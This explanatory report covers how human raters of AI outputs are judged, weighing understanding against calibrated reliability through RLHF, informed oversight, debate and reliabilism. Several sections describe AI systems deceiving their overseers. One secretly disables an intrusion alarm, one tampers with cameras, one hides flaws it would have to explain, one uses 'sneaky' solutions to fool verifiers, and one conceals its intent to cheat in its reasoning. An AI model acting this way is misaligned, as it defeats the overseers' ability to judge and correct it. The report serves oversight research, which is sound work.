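# What human raters of AI outputs need to know: understanding versus calibrated reliability

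## What raters do and what the two standards ask of them

Raters are people who score, compare or accept the outputs of AI systems. Some are online contractors, some are specialists such as doctors or programmers, and some are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Developers train AI systems on these verdicts, and both developers and outside researchers use them as evidence of how good or safe a system is. Both uses require verdicts that can be trusted, and there are two standards for deciding when they can be. The understanding standard requires the rater to understand an output well enough to see why it is right or wrong. Under the calibrated reliability standard, the rater needs a tested record of being right and a level of confidence that fits that record, but doesn't have to understand the output.

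The choice between the two standards matters mainly when raters cannot easily check what they rate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that this is often the case, because as AI systems overtake people in many fields, the people giving feedback lose the ability to tell whether an output is correct, helpful or safe.

### From a verdict to a trained model

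Raters usually compare two answers that an AI model has produced to the same request and mark the better one, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while most people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then discarded everything except which answer had won.

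Raters can look at only a tiny share of what a model might produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It assigns each answer a number. In the standard form, if answers A and B receive the numbers r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Then the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

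No step in this chain checks whether the rater was right. The winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert points out, and sometimes all of them are wrong. Raters also give too much weight to an answer's opening, length, formatting and agreement with what the user already believes, and these biases pass easily into the finished model. They are systematic errors, meaning they recur in a pattern, so collecting more ratings does not average them away.

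For some tasks, developers don't need raters. Software can run a program against a set of tests or compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, and the result can serve directly as the reward. This works only where a task has a clear right answer, a limit that *RubricHub* (2026) gives as the reason for seeking other kinds of feedback. Developers therefore rely on human judgement most for the tasks where it is hardest to check. Where no automatic check exists, two forms of supervision dominate, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026): comparisons, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an output.

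Ratings used as evidence look much like ratings used for training. On the public website Arena, users compare answers from different models in the same format that developers use for training data. Even when an AI system does the scoring, people often check it. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants can go beyond what a user asked for, uses an AI model as the scorer and checks it against human raters. The raters marked items as pass, partial or fail, gave a short reason, and stated their confidence from 1 to 5.

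Rater errors can greatly change what such evidence means. Suppose raters accept 70% of a model's answers. If they accept 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the model is right 75% of the time. If they still accept 90% of the correct answers but half of the wrong ones, the model is right only 50% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that when nobody knows how reliable the raters are, a single rating per output is usually not enough to determine the model's accuracy without added assumptions, repeated ratings or experts to settle them.

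### The rater as a research question

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then working with OpenAI, proposed studying the quality of human judges through experiments. They focused mainly on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. They argued that whether debate leads to true answers depends on whether people are good enough judges, which nobody knew. People might not be, because they can be biased, lack relevant knowledge, or face questions too complex for them to work out.

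Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might be able to find or train "superjudges" for debate, much as the Good Judgment Project had found and trained good forecasters. In that large study, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept it up for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results even a year or two later. But forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, while debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so there is no way to measure whether the judge got it right. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

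Irving later moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the problem. It describes raters who know less about a task than the model does and who express preferences about the model's outputs, with or without stating their confidence. They may have help from other AI systems, but these are also weaker than the model. For example, a judge may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. AISI asks how such judgements could still produce a model with good outputs. One idea it wants to test is giving less weight to verdicts a rater is unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

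### When the right answer is missing

The ground truth for an output is the correct verdict on it, which someone has to establish independently of the rater being tested. Suppose an AI system has written a 3,000-line program to move a bank's customer accounts from an old database to a new one. The rater who must accept or reject it trained as a biologist and can follow short scripts. Whether the program works is a matter of fact, but this rater may be unable to determine it.

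Cost is often the obstacle. Two engineers could spend a week going through the program and running it on a full copy of the bank's records, which is feasible for one program. But Lambert puts even a smaller contract for comparison data at about $500,000, and that excludes a week of engineering for every item, so such a check is affordable for a sample at best.

Sometimes a fault comes to light only after the rating has been used in training. If the program mishandles accounts opened on 29 February, nobody may notice until the next leap year. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a far more dangerous delay. Developers cannot safely test an advanced AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm. If they rely on an overly optimistic safety assessment, they may deploy the system before anyone has caught the mistake.

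For some outputs, nobody can supply the verdict, however much is spent. Irving and Askell foresaw questions that need more fields of expertise than any one person has, or deeper expertise than any human has. Bowkis and colleagues expect that the case for the safety of a very capable system may one day rest on arguments that people can't follow. These outputs still have a right answer. AISI assumes in its statement of the problem that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time.

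Raters can disagree on questions of taste without either being wrong. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A child could check whether a poem follows the rule. Lambert also thinks the poem written under the rule is better, but a reader who prefers the one written without it has made no error. Some disagreements about values are similar. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, accordingly list contested values and checks that exceed the rater's expertise as separate weaknesses of human supervision. A developer can learn about readers when raters disagree over which poem is better, but if they disagree about whether the bank program works, one of them is wrong. Both standards concern questions that have a right answer, though a real rating often involves taste as well.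 A medical answer, for example, can be accurate but too blunt.

### Two standards for one program

Verifiable understanding requires a rater to grasp why an output is right or wrong and to show this in a test. To rate the bank program, for example, the biologist would have to explain what it does when a customer's date of birth is missing, or find a fault that a tester had planted and explain what would go wrong. A biologist who cannot do this needs training or help, or the program should go to another rater.

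Calibrated reliability requires a rater to be right often enough, with confidence that matches how often they are right, even if they can't explain their verdicts. To check this, a tester gives the biologist 200 earlier programs whose correct verdicts engineers have already settled, known as reference items or gold items. Suppose the biologist gets 180 of them right and is about 90% sure on average. If that is good enough for the purpose, the biologist's verdict on the bank program counts, even if they relied on something as crude as how carefully the program reports its own errors. The person in charge must still assume that the bank program resembles those 200.

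A rater can meet either standard and fail the other. A database engineer may be able to explain every function in the program and still miss the one bad line, because few people can stay attentive for 3,000 lines. If that engineer is right on 150 of the 200 reference items while claiming to be 95% sure, the engineer understands the program but gives worse verdicts than the biologist. Knowing a field doesn't guarantee good judgement in it. Irving and Askell mention evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

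Many people are also usually right without being able to say why. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, but hardly anyone could specify what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues use this example of a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria, that is still easy to judge. They contrast it with fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as working out what a body of experiments implies about an AI system's safety. A rater may feel equally sure on both kinds of task, so confidence cannot replace the 200 reference items.

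*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, gives some support to both standards. It says the strength of a human check depends entirely on whether the reviewer's trust matches the system's actual reliability, which is close to the second standard, calibrated reliability. But it also warns that a check reaches only the layer the reviewer can observe, and that a clean-looking result can hide a defect in the reasoning behind it. That is a reason to want the first standard, understanding.

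### Calibration, discrimination, consistency and validity

Raters are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a rater gives 50 verdicts at 80% confidence and 40 prove correct, the rater is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, the hit rate is 60% and the rater is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is harder to judge from small samples. A rater whose true hit rate is 80% will get between 35 and 45 verdicts out of 50 right about 95% of the time, so 37 correct is no sign of overconfidence. A calibration curve plots the hit rate against stated confidence, and perfect calibration is the diagonal line. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* includes such curves for AI models, with a companion chart that greys out any confidence band with fewer than 25 observations. The same caution about small samples makes sense for human raters.

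Calibration alone does not make a rater useful. If the better answer in a set of pairs is on the left exactly half the time, a rater who says "50%" to every pair is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is better. This rater lacks discrimination, the ability to give different verdicts to good and bad outputs. A high hit rate can hide the same defect. The biologist was right on 180 programs out of 200, but if 180 of the 200 were sound, someone who accepted every program at 90% confidence would have the same hit rate and calibration, despite accepting all 20 faulty ones. A tester therefore has to look at results for sound and faulty outputs separately, or use a scoring rule, a formula that rewards both calibration and discrimination.

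Consistency means giving the same verdict again, or the same verdict as other raters. Changes in a question's wording can reduce it. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement of Irving and Askell's paper, mentions that including the word "morally" in a question can change people's judgements of how wrong an action is. Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no ground truth, but for the same reason it proves little about correctness. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will always agree, even when the shorter answer is right. Majority voting doesn't correct shared errors like this, which are mistakes that several raters make on the same items. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% when they err on the same items.

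Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call consistency "reliability", and AI researchers often do too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts pass or fail each piece of AI-generated social science by majority vote, and "inter-rater reliability" measures how far they agree. From here on, this report uses "reliability" to mean being right and "consistency" to mean agreement.

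A rating is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Lambert observes that users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Their ratings of its intelligence then partly measure its speed, even if the ratings are consistent. Asking raters the wrong question can also make their ratings invalid. Irving and Askell describe a trust game in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. In some communities, the right thing is to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return, even if everyone answered correctly.

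## Requiring understanding: what it means and how to test for it

The main argument for requiring understanding is that an AI system may learn facts in training that its raters don't know, and that their ratings can then reward it for doing harm. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, called the task of preventing this "informed oversight". The overseer in his argument is a rater whose scores are the training reward.

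### How ratings can reward harm

Suppose a company trains an AI system to defend its network against intruders, and the overseer gives a high score whenever the network appears safe. Christiano's argument then runs as follows:

1. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, so it favours whatever looks good to the overseer.
2. During training the system also acquires information about networks, because accurate predictions help it find high-scoring actions. The overseer may never have learned some of this.
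3. The overseer can see every bit the system sends and still not know what the bits do. A sequence that switches off the intrusion alarm may look like ordinary traffic.
4. Keeping intruders out and switching off the alarm then look the same, so both get a high score.
5. To score the harmful action correctly, the overseer would have to know what the system knows about it.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, states the condition formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y, and B(y) the overseer's score. If the AI system has no information that would improve on B(y) as an estimate of U(y), then as far as the system can tell, a higher score means a better action. An overseer more intelligent than the system can still fail this condition. For instance, a system asked for an original story could copy one from an obscure book, and an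 overseer who has never read the book would still reward it.

Overseers could give a low score to anything they don't understand, but Christiano thinks this would sacrifice too much, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Overseers who reject every such proposal give up much of what AI could do, and competitors may be less strict. The rule is also hard to apply, because overseers understand some of every action's consequences but not all of them.

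An overseer who waits to see the outcome still has to judge it by how it looks, so waiting doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model has information about the tampering that the people watching the footage lack.

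The overseer could also reward the system for explaining itself. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders) examines a version in which the reward is the overseer's score for the action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. This fails when a good explanation would lower the score by more than the bonus. Suppose the overseer would give a plan 9 points without knowing about a hidden flaw but only 3 after learning of it, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 2. The system would then get 5 points if it explained the flaw and 9 if it didn't.

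Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar case in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. But he thought people could still understand what the models of the time had done by reading the records, and needed AI help only because the records were long. That judgement has to be made again for each new generation of models.

### Universality

Christiano's full answer to the problem of informed oversight is a property he calls universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that the AI system knows. The overseer could be a large team, or a person who judges a debate between AI systems.

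In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano attributes knowledge to a program based on what it does as well as what it reports. For example, if a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, it is reasonable to say that the program "knows" the number is prime. A universal overseer has to match every belief that someone could reasonably attribute to the system in this way, including beliefs the system never states.

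To compare two sets of beliefs, Christiano brings in a third party. Write E¹ for the overseer's estimates, E² for the AI system's, and E for those of an onlooker. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

This means that the onlooker's best guess at X is the overseer's estimate, whatever the onlooker learns about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that the bank program loses data at 30%, and the AI system's behaviour implies 5%. The overseer dominates if the onlooker still settles on 30% after learning both numbers, and would also adopt the overseer's estimate on every other question.

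The demand is severe because AI systems often work by methods that nobody designed. Christiano considers a program that searches through many simple classifiers, keeps one that labels a set of training pictures well, and applies it to a new picture. The classifier's past success is a good reason to believe what it implies about the new picture's contents. A universal overseer therefore has to grasp everything the classifier implies about them, even if the classifier is opaque.

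No fixed overseer could dominate every possible system, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the system's complexity, ideally staying only slightly ahead. Whether the definition is met also depends on the onlooker. For example, a debate that Alice judges isn't universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob believes that Alice knows everything he does.

Christiano also doesn't ask the overseer to reverse-engineer every part of a system. An overseer may rely on an intuition because it works, just as mathematicians might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's guesses after proving many of them. But the overseer needs to know more when the same intuition also implies things that nobody can check. The most dangerous case is a source that gives correct answers to earn trust it will later exploit, because its record would look perfect until then.

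Universality is still a research goal. Christiano thought that none of the practical methods he listed would achieve it without additional mechanisms, so nobody can yet use it as an entry requirement for raters.

### Bowman's demand

Samuel Bowman, who studies debate with colleagues at New York University and Anthropic, has a narrower aim. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), he hopes that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, someone will have "fully understood why that answer is correct". That person needs to know enough to establish this one answer, but not everything the system knows.

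Bowman applies the demand for understanding to judges in debates. A judge may think that one debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections, but should still report 50–50 if that debater hasn't given a fully satisfactory reason to accept the answer. Many debates will then end without a verdict. Bowman accepts this because he cares more about correct verdicts than about always getting one. He argues that if an AI system proposes molecules to test against a new disease, a tentative answer that nobody can explain is of little use.

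But a judge can feel fully satisfied and still be wrong. In an early experiment by Bowman's group, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman doesn't want to rely only on one person checking a single argument, because that person's reasoning would have to be almost infallible. He therefore wants a second debater to attack whatever the judge is about to rely on. He also thinks the approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, however careful.

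### What the rater has to understand

Anyone who adopts the understanding standard has to say what the rater must understand. A rater can grasp one thing about the bank program from the previous section and miss another:

| What the rater understands | What the rater can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Say what "every account moved correctly" means, including for closed accounts | The claim is false |
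| Each step | Say what any given function does | The functions don't work together |
| The whole argument | Say why the functions together move every account, and what this depends on | A premise is false, such as an outdated description of the old database |
| The system that wrote it | Say what sort of program it tends to get wrong | This program has an unusual fault |

Bowman's demand has to apply to the whole argument, because understanding each step is not enough to understand the whole. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A rater should then be 99% sure of any single step but only 37% sure that all 100 are right.

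Knowing how a system reached an answer is different from being able to check the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "explainability" for an account of the model's own reasoning, right or wrong, and "legibility" for what lets a reader verify a solution, however the model found it. A rater can have either without the other, but legibility matters more for deciding whether to accept or reject a single output.

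With machine-checked proof, a person can safely leave part of the understanding to software. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to read the proof, but someone must read the statement closely, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the statement is that no account balance falls below zero, and balances are represented as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement is then true of every program, including one that lets customers withdraw money they don't have.

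Few outputs are entirely mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. The rater would then have to understand the formal statements and how they bear on the conclusion.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing their use can understand their capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. They do not have to understand why each output is right. For remote biometric identification,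 which includes recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 14 does not cover people who rate outputs only to train a model. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

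### Testing for understanding

Raters' own reports are a poor guide to how well they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Familiarity with an AI output can easily create the same illusion, especially when the output comes with a fluent explanation.

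The simplest test is therefore to have the rater explain the output in their own words. Asking for a summary of the bank program is too easy, because the rater can paraphrase the comments in the code. A tester learns more by removing the comments and asking the rater to trace one customer's data from the old database to the new one. A rater can still explain that part well enough to pass and miss a fault elsewhere. Some raters also fail because they explain badly, even though they can see that something is wrong.

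Planting a flaw tests whether the rater would notice one. For example, the tester changes a line so that the program drops accounts with a zero balance, then asks the rater where the fault is and what it would do. Asking for the location makes guessing much harder. If a program has ten functions, someone who guesses will find the faulty one 10% of the time, but will guess "sound" or "faulty" correctly half the time. The tester should mix in programs without a planted flaw, or raters will learn to report a fault every time. The tester doesn't need to verify the rest of the program to know where the planted flaw is, but a rater who instead finds an existing fault that nobody knew about may wrongly get no credit.

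Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones, but their difficulty can vary widely. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems incorrectly in ways that a checking program would miss. The early solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were almost entirely sound, with a single small error, such as turning one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. A rater who finds only obvious mistakes has given little evidence of understanding.

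Asking a rater what would change the verdict tests whether they see what the conclusion depends on. Suppose an AI system reports that most studies support a drug, and that 8 out of 12 found it effective. A rater who understands the argument can say that the conclusion still holds if one of the 8 belongs with the other 4, but not if two do. For a program, the tester can check the rater's prediction by changing an input and running the program. For a less formal argument, someone has to work out the correct prediction first. Testers can only ask about changes they have thought of, so the test won't reveal an assumption that neither they nor the rater has noticed.

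A related question tests whether the rater can use what they have understood. After reading the bank program, for example, the rater might have to say what it would do if two branches used the same account number. But an experienced engineer may answer from general knowledge without having read the program properly. A control group of engineers who have never seen the program can reveal this. If they do as well as the rater, the question tests general engineering knowledge. Bowman's colleagues took a similar precaution when they wrote questions about long stories for their debate experiments. They confirmed that people who had only about a minute to search the story could not answer the questions.

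Testing a rater by asking for explanations, predictions or answers to related questions requires a tester who knows the correct responses. When no available tester understands the subject well enough, the only remaining test is to plant a flaw in the output and see whether the rater finds it. Passing that test shows only that the rater can find flaws that a tester was able to invent.

### When nobody can find the flaw

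In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which came up in experiments on debate and defeat the demand for understanding. One debater breaks an argument into many steps that each look plausible. The opponent is sure that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't find it.

Their clearest example concerns prime numbers. If a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes, a quick procedure called the Miller–Rabin test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent must pick the range for which this is false. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater splits it into ten smaller ones and makes the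 same assertion about each. To win, the opponent would have to find a factor, which is practically impossible. Both debaters can therefore know that the argument is wrong without being able to show where the error is.

A judge who insists on full understanding will rightly reject such an argument, but must also reject honest arguments of the same form, in which every step is true and nobody can verify them all. A judge who instead accepts any argument in which the opponent finds no flaw will accept false conclusions.

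One solution is to have the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge, as in an earlier form of debate by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras. But this would take the amount of work that debate was supposed to save people from. For a program, it would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

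Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers published in 2025, changes the opponent's task. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the procedure on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover earns a reward only if it correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities.

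An obfuscated argument might have ten parts, one of them false, with neither the prover nor the estimator able to tell which. The estimator can still report that exactly one part is false and that each has a 10% chance of being that one, so the claim as a whole is false. If the prover then picks a part, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

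Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low reward on average, using only moderately more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can earn more, assuming that it can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up and that its argument is stable, so that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

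Formally, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. In the example of the 12 drug studies, 8 were favourable. If two of those 8, chosen at random, should have gone the other way, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because if exactly one claim is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly false.

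The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, arguments like the drug one need about 64 debates, and the ten-link chain needs about 1,000. The method suits mathematical proofs especially poorly, because one false step can leave the conclusion unproven. It works better with evidence from many separate studies.

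If arguments aren't stable, the estimator can still defeat false ones, but true ones may lose as well. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three people who found and corrected the error joined the paper as authors for a revised version in July 2026.

The theorem has other practical limits. It holds on average over a range of questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong result on any particular one. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each part added to a step, so every step must have few parts. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for building one needs the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The theorem also assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors, and experiments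 with language models, to later work.

Prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't satisfy Bowman's demand. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can check that fact quickly without understanding the program. The judge understands only the last claim, and the reason to trust the outcome is the rules of the debate.

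### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to write answers that people find easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this with school mathematics. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

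The team added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, alternated between a helpful role, in which the team rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a "sneaky" role, in which the team rewarded it for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. After each round, the team retrained the verifier from scratch on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately.

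By the end of training, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained model and far more often correct. They were still less often correct than those of the model trained for accuracy alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and the verifier didn't grow more robust when the two models were the same size.

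Evidence on deception was weaker. Contractors seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this came from a pilot study that the researchers considered flawed. Although the work is about legibility, the contractors only had to say whether a solution was correct, without explaining it or pointing to an error. Their accuracy is therefore evidence of reliability under time pressure.

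Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof that the answer is correct. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made a similar separation by reasoning at length before writing an answer for the user, and other developers followed. Raters then had two texts they might want to understand. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. Rewarding text for looking acceptable can therefore make it less informative, even when the purpose is oversight.

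The mathematics experiment also depended on an answer key, because rewarding either role required knowing which solutions were correct. Kirchner and colleagues left training without such a key to future work. Hubinger counts oversight that can scale without ground truth among the main things alignment research still needs.

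## Accepting a track record instead of understanding

The main philosophical support for the calibrated reliability standard is reliabilism, a theory of when a belief is justified. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set it out in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". In his view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable.

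### Reliabilism

Before Goldman, many philosophers looked for justification in reasons that people could find by examining their own minds. The understanding standard has much in common with that view. Goldman instead considered a belief justified if it came from a process that usually leads to the truth, such as perception, memory or good reasoning, rather than one that often leads to error, such as guesswork, wishful thinking or hasty generalisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above 50% and can be below 100%.

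Having good reasons for a verdict is not enough if the rater doesn't base the verdict on them. Suppose a rater has seen test results showing that a program fails, but rejects it only because rejecting is quicker. The rejection is correct and the rater could defend it, but a rater who works this way will often be wrong. A record of the rater's verdicts on many programs will expose this habit, even though asking for an explanation may not.

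Goldman treats reasoning separately from perception, because good reasoning leads to true conclusions only if the premises are true. If a rater judges programs from AI-written summaries, false summaries will produce false verdicts, however well the rater reasons. A tester therefore has to measure the rater's accuracy with the same kind of summaries the rater will use at work.

Calibrated reliability is stricter than Goldman's theory, which requires only that the process is in fact reliable. For raters, calibrated reliability also requires that someone has tested the process and that the rater's confidence matches the results.

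### How chicken sexers learn

Philosophers often illustrate reliabilism with chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females for egg producers. In the usual story, they are almost always right but don't know how they do it. Sexers do say such things, and Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, cites one who reported seeing nothing but still knowing that the chick was male.

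Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed sexers who could explain more than that. They looked for the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead, which some described as round in males and pointy in females. They also said they matched chicks to types they had learned, and rare types took years to master. They estimated that they needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and eventually reached 99.4%, at almost 1,000 chicks an hour.

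Chick sexers learned by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked. If sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. Horsey writes that training also involves pointing out the cues explicitly, but none of the sexers interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of them. Schools may have differed, since Horsey describes two-year courses in Japan and the interviews took place in the United States.

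Employers had good reason to keep careful records because they paid for accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid 1 cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right less than 97.2% of the time would have lost money. But sexers could keep possible mistakes out of the record by calling doubtful chicks male. The hatchery had no use for males, so nobody was likely to find a female among them. Raters' records can miss mistakes in the same way if developers run the programs that a rater accepts and throw away the rest.

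Biederman and Shiffrar also found that a short explanation can greatly improve accuracy. They showed 18 pictures, many of them of rare and difficult types, to people who knew nothing about chicks. Half then spent about a minute reading a one-page explanation of where the bead is and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 84%, while the other half did slightly worse the second time they took the test. The professionals scored 72%.

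The result weakens the claim that nobody can put the sexers' ability into words, but it doesn't show that the novices are better sexers. Professionals can squeeze a live chick to see how the bead changes shape, which they can't do with a picture, and handling the chick is itself a skill. The sexers are still a good example of justified trust without full understanding, because a hatchery could rely on their records whether or not they could describe the bead.

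### Clairvoyants and thermometers

The best-known objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. Norman has never checked them and has no evidence that he has such a power. One morning, a hunch leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational even though the process behind it is reliable, because as far as Norman can tell, he has no way of knowing where the president is.

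Keith Lehrer's 1990 example of Mr Truetemp replaces clairvoyance with technology. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer that puts thoughts about the temperature into Truetemp's head. He suddenly believes it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he is right. But he has no reason to think he can sense the temperature so precisely, since other people can't.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence against his own clairvoyance. If he were clairvoyant, he would have had other hunches, checked some of them by ordinary means, and found them correct. He remembers no such checks, so he should conclude that he probably doesn't have the power. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, finds this persuasive and tests it with the case of a clairvoyant baby, who has not lived long enough to expect a record of confirmed hunches. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief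 is justified.

A tested record removes BonJour's complaint. Suppose Norman writes down 200 hunches, a friend checks them against the news, and 196 are right. He still can't explain his power, but he now has a reason to trust the next hunch. The biologist who judged 180 of 200 reference programs correctly is in the same position. BonJour could answer that the evidence from the record justifies the belief, and that reliability alone never did. Beddor also favours combining reliabilism with a requirement for evidence. Anyone deciding whether to use a rater's verdicts needs that evidence whichever philosopher is right.

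The record must come from a check that could have shown the rater to be wrong. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and counts this as another correct reading. But she knows about the tank only from the gauge, so even a broken gauge would get a perfect record. Testers make the same mistake if they score raters against a reward model trained on those raters' own verdicts.

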